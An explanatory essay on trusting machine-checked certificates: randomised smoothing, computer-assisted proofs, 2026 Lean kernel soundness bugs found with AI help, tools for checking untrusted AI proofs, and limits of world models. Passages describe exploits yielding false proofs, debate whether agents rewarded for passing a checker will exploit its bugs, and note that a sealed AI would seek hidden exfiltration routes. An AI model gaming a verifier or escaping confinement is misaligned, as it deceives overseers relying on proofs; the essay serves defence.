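Randomised smoothing avoids following every operation inside a network, so it works for networks of any size. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise in each pixel comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the winning answer with probability p, and p is above one half, no change to the input shorter than

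r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since Φ(1.28) is 0.9, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 give a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If black is 0 and white is 1, a radius of 0.64 allows a single pixel to change by almost 0.64 if the others stay the same. If the change is spread evenly over all 784 pixels of a small image, each pixel can change by about 0.023, or about 6 grey levels out of 255.

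The formula comes from the worst case, which is a straight boundary between two answers. If the input is a distance d inside the boundary, noise leaves it on the same side with probability Φ(d/σ), so p = 0.9 means d = 1.28σ. Moving the input by d takes it to the boundary, where the probability is one half. For the same p, a boundary of any other shape requires moving the input at least as far to bring the probability down to one half.

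Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates it from a sample. If 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies get the answer "stop sign", the certifier can state with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.9, and can certify a radius of 0.64. The remaining 0.1% is the failure probability, an upper limit on how often an unlucky sample leads the certifier to claim too large a radius. It isn't the probability that an attack succeeds or that the sign is really something else. If p is in fact at least 0.9, the guarantee covers every change within the radius, including one chosen by an attacker.

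Someone who issues a million such certificates should expect up to 1,000 of them to be false. A dishonest developer could also repeat the sampling 1,000 times and publish the best run, with up to a 63% chance of producing a false certificate. The recipient can prevent this by drawing new samples. The failure probability is easy to reduce, since 9,150 matching answers out of 10,000 are enough to bring it below one in a million.

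The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so a single run of the network without noise has no certificate. In practice, the smoothed classifier estimates its vote from a finite sample, so it will occasionally return the wrong winner.

Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, can also use conformal prediction, a statistical method with a weaker guarantee. In its simplest form, the tool draws 999 random inputs from the permitted range and records the lowest score. The probability that one more random input scores lower is at most 1 in 1,000, because each of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely to be the lowest. This may be enough for random sensor noise, but it doesn't protect against an attacker, who will look for the rare inputs that the sample missed.

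### Replacing an equation with small steps

Even without rounding, programs that simulate physical systems can make errors because they advance in steps, while physical equations usually describe continuous change. Take the equation y′ = y², in which y grows at a rate equal to its own square, and start with y = 1 at time 0. The exact solution is y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. A program that takes ten steps of 0.1, adding 0.1 × y² each time, reaches only 6.13. A certificate that the program's value stays below 7 would be valid, but that bound would be false for the exact solution.

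Mathematicians face this difficulty when they study whether a fluid's motion can break down. A simulation alone could not have established the result in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), because a program can step past an infinite value, as in the example, or produce rapid growth that the true solution doesn't have.

A computer-assisted proof can show that an exact solution exists near an approximate one. *On the non-uniqueness of solutions of the axi-symmetric swirl-free Navier-Stokes equations, II* (2026) describes the common approach, which combines rigorous error bounds with a fixed-point argument. As a small example, suppose an unreliable program outputs 1.414 for the square root of 2. Its square is 1.999396, so it misses the equation x² = 2 by 0.000604, which is called the residual. A small residual doesn't by itself prove that an exact solution is nearby.

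To prove that, define the correction T(x) = x − (x² − 2)/2.828. If T(x) = x, then x² = 2. T moves 1.414 by 0.000214 and shrinks the distance between any two points within 0.001 of 1.414 by a factor of more than 1,000. It therefore maps the interval from 1.413 to 1.415 into itself. By a standard theorem, T leaves exactly one point in the interval unchanged, and that point is √2. Interval arithmetic can check all these inequalities despite rounding.

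*Nonuniqueness of Leray-Hopf solutions to the unforced incompressible 3D Navier-Stokes Equation* (2025) uses the same idea to prove that the equations of fluid flow can have more than one solution, within a broad class, from the same starting state. The authors first solved the equations approximately in a large but finite region, which they divided into small pieces. They then extended the result to the whole of space, rewrote it in a form that conserves the fluid's volume exactly, and refined it until the residual was small enough. A rigorous error analysis showed that an exact solution lies nearby. Its distance from the approximation didn't matter, as long as the exact solution was nonzero somewhere and had the required instability.

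*Asymptotically Self-Similar Blowup for 3D Incompressible Euler* (2026), which studies a frictionless fluid, puts the program that finds the approximation in a separate folder and says readers can skip it when checking the proof. The stability argument is usually the difficult part. According to *Analytic finite-rank corrections for singularly weighted estimates in a computer-assisted proof* (2026), this argument must be strong enough to control both the residual and the growth of small disturbances.

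A certificate for a controller needs the same link between the approximation and the equation. One set of problems in the 2026 competition asks for a proof that a Lyapunov function keeps falling for a drone with a neural-network controller, so that the drone settles down. To keep the problem simple, its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The proofs are about the imitation, and would apply to the original equations only if the difference between the two had a bound smaller than the margin in the proof.

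## Deciding whether to trust the checker

In Lean, `False` is a formal statement that should have no proof. Because `False` implies every other statement, anyone who got the kernel to accept a proof of it could add one line and prove Fermat's Last Theorem, or its negation. For many years people found very few bugs in Lean that made this possible. In the summer of 2026, AI systems helped to find several within weeks, and one had allowed a "disproof" of a famous conjecture.

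### What one Lean proof relies on

An accepted proof establishes its formal statement only if the whole trusted computing base worked. For one Lean proof it has six layers.

| Layer | Its job | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Fixes the rules of proof | The rules themselves allow a proof of `False` |
| Kernel | Applies the rules to every step | The kernel skips a check |
| Compiler and runtime | Turn the kernel's source code into a running program and manage its memory | The program reuses memory that still holds part of a proof |
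| Operating system | Keeps programs and files apart | Code inside the submitted proof alters the checker |
| Hardware | Carries out the instructions | A bit in memory flips |
| Build and delivery | Produce the Lean download and the compiled proof files | The download contains a faulty library |

Lean's logic is a form of type theory. It gives every object a type and treats paradoxical definitions, such as the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, as errors of grammar. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner for mathematicians who are used to set theory. The paper translates set theory into a logic of the same family as Lean's, and a version of that logic back into set theory with extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore give a contradiction in the extended set theory. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) warns that his consistency proof for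 an earlier version of Lean no longer applies directly because Lean 4 added new features. The bugs of 2026, however, were programming mistakes, not contradictions in the logic.

Random hardware errors are a small risk. An error would do harm only if it occurred just as the kernel was about to reject a bad proof and turned the rejection into an acceptance. Repeating the check on another machine makes the risk negligible.

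The delivery layer failed in Lean's portable Linux downloads. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), until August 2026 these downloads contained an old version of GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic with very large whole numbers. Bugs in that version can make Lean accept false results in rare cases, and reading all of Lean's own source code would not have revealed them.

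### Checking a proof from a stranger

Buzzard, writing on Xena, sets out four questions to ask about an AI-generated Lean proof: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses and whether a second kernel agrees. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends more checking when the author may be trying to cheat than when the author is honest, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the first group.

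Compiling a Lean file runs its author's code, which can do anything the reviewer's account can do, including deleting files or tampering with Lean. Buzzard therefore compiles AI-generated proofs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access. If the compilation succeeds, Lean's editor shows a blue double check mark beside the theorem. The mark means the kernel has accepted a proof of the theorem from the definitions, theorems and axioms it builds on. It appears even if one of those earlier theorems contains `sorry`, so the reviewer also has to list the axioms.

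Besides `sorry` and axioms the author has invented, the list can reveal *native evaluation*. Suppose a proof relies on a large number being prime. The kernel can do the calculation itself, but this may be slow. The author can instead have Lean compile the calculation, run it at full speed and record the result as an axiom. The proof then depends on the compiler and on any hand-written code that replaces Lean's own definitions. Independent kernels can't check this step because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

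The list of axioms can change for harmless reasons. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about even numbers that uses two axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and three under Lean 4.36.0, because the newer version finds a different proof of a library fact, and that proof uses the axiom of choice. All three axioms are standard, so the theorem is as well established as before. A reviewer should worry about axioms outside the standard three.

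An author who wants to cheat can also interfere with the list or with the theorem's meaning, for example by redefining the symbol `+` in the submitted files. The comparator tool deals with this. The reviewer writes the formal statement in a separate "challenge" file, perhaps like this:

```
theorem fermat (x y z n : ℕ) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y)
    (hn : 3 ≤ n) : x^n + y^n ≠ z^n := sorry
```

The `sorry` is harmless here because the challenge file only states what the author has to prove. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the submitted theorem is the one in the challenge file and has the kernel check the proof again. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the reviewer also supplies a list of permitted axioms. Comparator can also send the exported proof to nanoda, an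 independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

The Lean Language Reference recommends comparator whenever a proof might be malicious, which by its own definition covers most AI output. Even with comparator, the reviewer has to trust that the logic is consistent, that comparator and its sandbox work, that the checkers don't all have bugs that let the same invalid proof through, and that the challenge file matches what the reviewer meant.

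### What it took to recheck the Fermat proof

For Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a human wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that checks each theorem separately and assumes the other theorems its proof cites. Separate checks are not enough, because they can pass circular proofs. For example, the false theorems 1 = 2 and 2 = 1 each follow from the other in one step, so both would pass if each proof cited the other theorem.

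According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a Claude agent pointed out within half an hour of the last proof that the result still needed an independent recheck. The plan was to fetch all the theorems again, recompile them from source on other machines, match every proof to its statement, and confirm that each proof used only the standard axioms and the theorems it declared. The last step was to check that the theorems didn't cite one another in a loop. Anthropic reports that the version checked in August, which also contained about 533,000 smaller lemmas, passed the checking tools comparator and nanoda.

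Buzzard tried to compile the proof on his own machine, which soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, and the proof compiled. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that compiling it took nearly twenty times as long as compiling Mathlib. Buzzard counted 13.4 million lines in the proof, a little over five times as many as in Mathlib, so each line took almost four times as long on average.

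This is still far less work than finding the proof, but it weakens one attraction of certificates, that a sceptic can check them without special resources. The difficulty is growing. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He writes that the current way of sending proofs to external kernels doesn't scale to such sizes. Checking proofs at that scale needs a more compact file format and kernels that recheck only what has changed.

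### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that the halve-or-triple program described earlier reaches 1 from every starting number. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the soundness bug. The Lean team submitted a fix within an hour, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026).

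The bug in Lean's kernel concerned the definition of new data types. Some definitions are nested, such as a tree in which every branching point holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites these in a simpler form. The rewriting could remove parts of a definition before the kernel had checked them, and a malformed expression hidden in such a part led to a proof of `False`. Nanoda did check those parts, but an unrelated bug, a missing check on the name of a type, caused it to accept the expression in Kumar's proof.

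Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the kernel's bug, because the part of Lean that translates what an author types rejects the expressions that would trigger it. Kumar's proof bypassed that part with metaprogramming, which is Lean code that constructs other Lean code. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura rejects this because an attacker could also write the compiled proof files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions itself. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that running Comparator with only the official kernel did not protect against the bug either.

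An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and the fix came out a week before anyone reported Lean's bug, but the copy that accepted the proof was a week old. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests that both bugs were found in the same month because models had become strong enough to find them. Either way, a recipient should use the newest version of every kernel and recheck important old proofs when a new version comes out.

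### Eight soundness bugs in one summer

A search in March 2026 had produced seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel, but this was poor evidence that Lean's kernel had no such bugs. Patrick Hulin found one in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the fix came out three days before Kumar published his proof. Hulin's bug was less serious, because an attacker's code had to run in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, and that comparator was not affected.

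Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five confirmed soundness bugs, including Hulin's, the Collatz bug and three of Selsam's. Two of them could make comparator accept an invalid proof when it ran without a second kernel. Later in August Selsam reported three more ways to prove `False`.

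One of these came from an attempt to save time. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition, and it stored the pairs that had passed. If a had matched b and b had matched c, it treated a and c as matching too. But its test sometimes fails to match equal expressions, so a and c might not have matched when compared directly. The result could therefore depend on the order of the comparisons, and an OpenAI agent used this to build two different proofs of `False`. The kernel now stores only the exact pairs it has compared.

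The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) points out that all three needed specially constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources and not for people who compile only their own code. This is reassuring for Mathlib, whose contributors wanted genuine proofs, but less so for someone who receives a proof from an AI system.

### Bugs below the kernel

A program with a correct proof can still fail because of a bug in the software it runs on. An AI-written Lean version of the zlib compression library, lean-zip, came with a proof that decompression recovers the original data. But someone who tested it found two bugs. One let an attacker stop the program from doing its job (a denial of service), which no specification had ruled out. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program.

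A commenter on Hacker News objected that the article about these bugs had a misleading title, because its author had found no error in the proven code. The commenter also stressed that the bugs were in the runtime, not the kernel. Both points are correct, but the official kernel runs on the same runtime, so the two are not fully separate.

Lean's kernel could accept a false proof even if all its checks were correct, as Selsam's third bug showed in August. Lean's runtime counts how many places refer to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches 0. The 32-bit counter could overflow, which made the runtime free memory the kernel was still using. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use this to produce a proof of `False`. The bug didn't affect Nanoda because it doesn't use Lean's runtime.

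Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another way to make a bad proof look verified. Researchers at the security company used GPT-5.6 to find a fault in the Lean function that cuts pieces out of text. They used the fault to make a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear in the editor with blue check marks. This was not a kernel bug either, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. A screenshot of the check marks is therefore very weak evidence that a proof is valid.

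### How much a second checker adds

Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand. If their faults are independent, the probability that both accept the same bad proof is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The August bugs suggest that the faults are not independent. Selsam reported six confirmed soundness bugs in Lean, and nanoda shared one of them. If every bug is equally likely to let a bad proof through and that proportion is typical, a bad proof that gets past the first checker has about a 1 in 6 chance of getting past the second. Both then accept about 1 bad proof in 6,000, which is over 160 times as many as if the faults were independent. Six bugs are too few for a reliable estimate, but even if the checkers shared only 1% of their faults, both would accept a bad proof about 11 times as often as independent checkers would.

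Some pairs of checkers share more bugs than others. Carneiro's Lean4Lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the Collatz bug too because its code for handling data types was translated from the official kernel. But the Lean developers believe it lacked the bug that nanoda shared. A recipient who adds a checker should choose one whose author worked from the rules of the logic rather than from an existing kernel's code.

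The calculation also assumes that bad proofs arise by accident. Even with independent faults, an AI system that produced 100,000 different bad proofs a day would get one past both checkers every ten days on average. A deliberate search is much more efficient, because someone who knows one bug in each checker can try to combine them in a single proof, as the Collatz proof did. If that works, the proof passes both checkers every time.

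Researchers disagree about whether AI systems will do this unprompted. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* argues that agents rewarded for getting past a formal checker that isn't robust will learn to exploit its bugs, and it offers a public wager on the question. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls the danger theoretical so far because he has not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. But such training would reward an exploit as much as a genuine proof, and the extra checks add little work for a proof of ordinary size.

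Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. He wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. He compares storing complete proofs for them to towing a spare car everywhere and then finding that it doesn't start either. Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda, an independent checker, had caught all the bugs Selsam had found in the official kernel by then. Nobody had used those bugs in a proof offered as genuine, so Paulson could still say that no real error had been caught. But a second checker would have stopped anyone who tried to exploit them.

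### Smaller kernels and verified kernels

Paulson's own remedy is to put less in the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for data types, and a mistake in those rules can make `False` provable. HOL Light and HOL4, two older proof assistants, start from a few basic axioms and construct data types and recursive functions from them. A programming mistake in one of these constructions can make it fail but can't produce a proof of something false, because the kernel still checks every step. Paulson admits that the constructions are laborious.

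These systems also don't need to store proofs. Only the kernel's functions can create a theorem value, so its existence shows that the kernel approved each step. But an outsider has to rerun the author's program alongside the kernel, whereas a stored proof can go to a separate checker that never runs the author's code. De Moura lists this separation among the main advantages of stored proofs, and it matters most when the author may be hostile. Moving to another system would also mean giving up Mathlib, which according to Hales has nearly 300,000 theorems.

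The alternative is to prove that the kernel is correct. Carneiro began this with Lean4Lean, which can check all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. The work exposed one soundness bug early on. The proof didn't yet cover data types, where the Collatz bug was, and de Moura expects that finishing this part would have revealed that bug. In December 2026, Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had completed the missing theory, but nobody had published it.

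During his leave in the summer of 2026, Breitner first had Claude build a checker that justified each step in set theory, so that every accepted proof would come with its own certificate. The extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. He then supervised Claude as it wrote a new kernel, con-leche, and proved it consistent. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation in which all the accepted statements are true. `False` is not true in any model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. The verified kernel is still fast, checking Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, con-leche was one of the tools people used to check it.

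The theorem about con-leche assumes that a form of set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a kernel bug could in principle have let a mistake through, although the mistake would have had to occur in a proof that people and AI systems meant to be genuine. The theorem also covers only con-leche's source code, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make the running checker give a wrong answer.

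To reduce that last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's runtime is unlikely to exist in Rust's as well. Since October 2026, the command `lake check --paranoid` has run a proof through nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-ron, and through a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects damaged memory. This combination is better than any one remedy because the verification guards against mistakes in the checking algorithm, and the second language guards against many faults in the software that runs it.

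Tests are the easiest protection to use but the least complete. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite, had 36 checkers in December 2026 and includes the Collatz exploit, so a new kernel that repeats the mistake will fail. Carneiro warns that tests mostly catch frequent, minor errors, whereas soundness bugs tend to occur in cases the developer never considered. AI systems that search for exploits can now find some of those cases.

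For most proofs, the kernel is not the most likely place to find a mistake. In November 2026, Artificial Wasteland, a small website, used Buzzard's questions to check the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

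## Listing what the proof assumes about the physical world

Even a perfect kernel confirms only that a conclusion follows from the statements in the file. It can confirm that a car stops in time according to certain equations, but not that the real car obeys them. Every proof about a physical system therefore has the form

if the world model holds, then the property holds.

The checker establishes this conditional as a whole. Whether the world model holds is a matter for measurement, experience and judgement.

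### A car that stops in time

Suppose a car drives at up to 20 metres per second (72 km/h). It detects obstacles from far away and brakes fully as soon as its sensor reads 42 metres or less. The claim is that the car never hits a stationary obstacle. According to the world model, the sensor is wrong by at most 2 metres and the brakes take at most 0.5 seconds to act. The coefficient of friction between tyre and road, μ, is at least 0.7, a reasonable figure for dry asphalt.

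The car covers up to 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before the brakes act. After that it needs v²/(2μg) metres, where v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The total is at most

10 + 20²/(2 × 0.7 × 9.81) = 10 + 29.1 = 39.1 metres.

When the sensor reads 42 metres, the obstacle is at least 40 metres away, so the car stops with at least 0.9 metres to spare. The core of the formal statement, without its proof, could look like this in Lean:

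```
theorem stops_in_time (v t μ d : ℝ)
    (hv : 0 ≤ v ∧ v ≤ 20) (ht : t ≤ 0.5)
    (hμ : 0.7 ≤ μ) (hd : 40 ≤ d) :
    v * t + v^2 / (2 * μ * 9.81) ≤ d
```

If rain lowers μ to 0.4, the car needs 61 metres to stop and hits an obstacle 40 metres away at about 46 km/h. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this road, because the condition `hμ` fails. On a dry road, a sensor error of 4 metres is enough to cause a collision at about 14 km/h.

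A careful reader could foresee both failures from the numbers in the conditions, but the conditions don't mention the slope of the road. The formula v²/(2μg) assumes level ground. On a 10% downhill slope the car needs about 44 metres to stop, so it can hit the obstacle at 25 km/h even though every listed condition holds. Running `#print axioms` wouldn't reveal this assumption, because the theorem needs only the standard axioms. The reader has to ask where the formula comes from and when it stops being accurate.

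The assumptions in a world model can also contradict each other, which makes a proof vacuous. One file might require μ to be at least 0.7 while another, written for winter, requires it to be at most 0.2. The author can rule this out by giving one set of values that meets all the conditions, such as v = 20, t = 0.5, μ = 0.7 and d = 40.

### Properties, specifications, implementations and reality

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) distinguishes four levels that discussions of verification often conflate. A property is something that should always or never be true. A specification describes what the system does, and the implementation does it. The fourth level is reality, which is what people ultimately care about. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a Python testing tool used by about a million developers, and he likes formal verification but thinks many papers overclaim for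 it.

| Level | In the braking example | How the next level can fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The car never hits a stationary obstacle | 42 metres is too short on a wet road |
| Specification | Brake fully when the sensor reads 42 metres or less | The code contains a bug |
| Implementation | The controller's code | A brake pipe leaks |
| Reality | The car on the road | |

Ordinary program verification proves that an implementation meets its specification. Guaranteed Safe AI adds a world model so that a proof can also cover the desired property. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each possibility would or wouldn't be a problem.

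The slope supports his objection. No proof would have revealed it, while an engineer listing the ways a car can fail to stop might well have thought of hills. But a list of dangers doesn't show that 42 metres is enough on a dry, level road. That takes a calculation, and a proof ensures the calculation is right for every speed up to the limit.

### Dickson's case against guarantees

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification would not produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. He wrote that proofs work on symbols, and that biology, chemistry and physics have nothing like a complete set of rules for the situations these threats involve. Engineers who simulate a bridge, for example, treat the result as an estimate of how likely the bridge is to fail.

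Dickson's example of what verification does achieve is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but their proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes around 20% of the risk to software. If each failure has a single cause, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

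Dickson mainly criticised Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesisers should not run without a proof of safety. He took this to mean predicting what a new virus would do to a human body. In 2022 a leading group simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, one of the simplest known. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to cause harm. Simulating that many cells for one year would take roughly 10¹⁸ times as much computation, even if human cells were as simple as the one in the study.

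The simulation would also need a starting point. Dickson notes that researchers at Google had spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which filled 1.4 petabytes. At the same resolution, a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes, and that is only one organ of one person. Hatfield-Dodds is just as dismissive of the DNA proposal, which he says would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

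Dickson expected AI to help find proofs but saw little sign that it would soon supply the models or the measurements. AI now helps find proofs on a scale that few people predicted. The evidence so far also supports his doubts about models and measurements. ARIA's programme, for instance, turned to software before physical systems.

He went too far in saying that no engineered system had a proof of this kind. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin published a formal verification of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, in 2015, and US aviation authorities have since adopted the system. But that proof covers a simplified problem in which aircraft follow the system's advice and have no mechanical faults, so it is a guarantee about the physical world only to the extent that real pilots and engines behave that way.

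### Guarding a few dangerous machines

Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark were not asking anyone to simulate a human body. Biohazard laboratories already have rules about what they may make, and committees that approve risky work. A synthesiser could apply the same rules by making only sequences that a governing body has signed as safe. The statement to prove is then "this machine makes nothing without a valid signature", which involves no biology. Proving it requires a model of the machine's control chip and of the sensors that erase the chip's secret keys if someone opens the case.

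This fully answers the objection about simulation, but the proof no longer covers harm. The committee still judges that, and it can be wrong. People can also keep using older synthesisers they own, so the scheme needs laws and inspections as well as proofs. The narrower version is the better proposal, though Dickson's reading was somewhat understandable, since the original paper did call for designs that were provably safe for humans.

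A guard of this kind works best when the danger has to pass through one machine. Another participant in the exchange described a program that sends ordinary requests over the internet which trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. To rule this out, the world model would have to contain the code of every server the program might reach, including bugs that nobody has found. The guard could instead block all connections, but few people would want the program without them.

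Omohundro also expects AI to take over much of the modelling. He points out that some guarantees can be proved without simulation. For example, if a weight hangs on an ideal spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and the total energy is 2 joules, the weight can never move more than 0.2 metres from its resting point, because at that distance the spring holds all the energy. This one-line argument covers all future time. Engineering handbooks contain many such results, as well as design rules that have kept millions of bridges standing. AI systems could translate these into Lean and prove that each new design follows them.

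A critic replied that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and exploit something the rules leave out. Omohundro accepts that present engineering practice would not withstand a powerful AI adversary, and wants models that cover everything a specified kind of attacker could do. AI modelling is therefore a good answer where engineers have long experience and the designer is honest, because a proof that a design follows the rules replaces a tedious human audit. It isn't yet an answer for designs from an untrusted AI system, the case that motivated the proposal.

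A proof's usefulness also depends on the model of the physical world it starts from. In 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. A circuit diagram assumes that power sources never fail, so a proof from the diagram that the ship keeps its power would be easy and useless. A proof from the basic laws of physics would be far too complicated for anyone to write. Engineers therefore need a model between these extremes, and have to choose which faults to include in it. Omohundro concedes that nobody can prevent physical failures altogether, and aims to limit their probability and the damage they do.

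### Cautious models, probabilities and monitors

Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI reply to Dickson that they never promised a failure rate of zero. Their framework allows for a limit on the probability of harm, deliberately pessimistic models, and monitors that check for signs that the model is wrong. The braking example shows the drawbacks of each.

A pessimistic designer could assume that μ may be as low as 0.1, as on ice. The guarantee would then cover almost every road, but at 72 km/h the car would have to brake for anything within 216 metres. If it kept the 42-metre rule, it could go no faster than about 30 km/h, even on a dry day in summer. Few drivers would buy a car with either restriction.

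A limit on probability requires weaker assumptions. Suppose records show that μ is below 0.7 in at most 1 in 1,000 emergency stops. If the other assumptions hold, the probability of a collision in an emergency stop is also at most 1 in 1,000. Dickson answers that such a figure is of little use for a DNA synthesiser, because a single failure could be catastrophic and some users will be trying to cause one. He is right about deliberate attacks, since records of past weather contain no information about a saboteur who pours oil on the road. For rain and worn tyres, though, a car maker needs an honest estimate of the risk.

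A monitor checks an assumption while the system runs. The car can estimate its grip from how much the wheels slip, and when the estimate falls to 0.4 it can lower its top speed to 57 km/h so that it can still stop within 40 metres. The designer then needs to assume only that the estimate is accurate, not that the weather is dry. But the car can't measure the grip on a patch of ice before its wheels reach it. The system also needs a safe response to an alarm, such as slowing the car. A synthesiser has no such response if the virus it made has already left the building.

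The reply therefore succeeds where conditions vary by chance, where people can accept a small known risk, and where stopping is safe. Many uses of AI in transport and industry fit this description, but the threats that worried Dickson most do not.

### Side channels

A side channel is a route by which information escapes through a physical effect that the designer's model leaves out. The password program that gave away its letters through its running time had one. Electric power is another common route. A textbook method of computing a digital signature goes through the secret key one binary digit at a time. It squares a number for every digit and, if the digit is 1, also does a multiplication. For the key 1011, the steps are

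square, multiply, square, square, multiply, square, multiply.

If a signing device draws more power for a multiplication than for a squaring, an attacker who measures its power use can read off the key. A proof that nobody can work out the key from the signatures would remain valid, because the attacker got the key from the power measurements instead. The mistake was in modeling the attacker as someone who could see only the signatures.

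If a program's power use reveals its secret key, programmers can add power use to the model and make the program perform the same steps for every key. A new proof can then cover the repair, but it won't cover the faint radio signals or sounds that a chip gives off unless someone adds those too. No proof can show that the model includes every signal that could leak the key, because that depends on what instruments attackers can build.

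Physical effects can also let an attacker interfere with a program. Programs rely on memory to preserve stored data. The Rowhammer attack repeatedly reads certain memory cells until the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring cells, which an attacker can use to steal cryptographic keys. Omohundro cites Rowhammer as a problem that calls for a formal model of the chip's electrical behaviour, one level below the usual model of ones and zeros. Such a model could rule out this attack, but it would have its own assumptions, for instance about temperature and manufacturing faults. The recipient would still have a list of assumptions to read, though probably a shorter and safer one.

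The same caution applies to a proof that an AI system cannot send data out of a sealed computer, because the proof covers only the cables and ports included in its model of the computer. A capable system inside would have strong reason to look for other ways to send data out.

### A checked theorem about lattices

Security proofs in cryptography also have an "if" part, but it concerns mathematics as well as the physical world. A typical proof shows that if a certain problem is too hard for any feasible computer, then an eavesdropper can't read the message. Nobody has proved that the problems behind public-key encryption are hard, so cryptographers assume they are. In November 2026 an AI system cast doubt on one such assumption, and the episode helps show what a machine-checked theorem does and doesn't settle.

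A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Finding certain points in it seems to be very hard even for a quantum computer. Two US standards rely on this difficulty: ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both use structured lattices, which consist of k blocks of size n with an algebraic pattern that makes them efficient. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results from an internal Claude model, with proofs in Lean. According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), one paper describes a new quantum attack and the other three support the security of lattice systems.

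For a fixed k, the attack takes about n^(c × log n) steps, where c is some constant. This grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ. But a theorem about growth can be true without specifying c, and the number of steps at any particular n depends heavily on c. With base-2 logarithms and n = 256, the block size in both standards, the attack would take 2⁶⁴ steps if c were 1, which is within reach of a large ordinary data centre. If c were 20, it would take 2¹²⁸⁰ steps, far more than the 2²⁵⁶ needed by a 2ⁿ-step attack, and it would become the faster of the two only when n was in the thousands.

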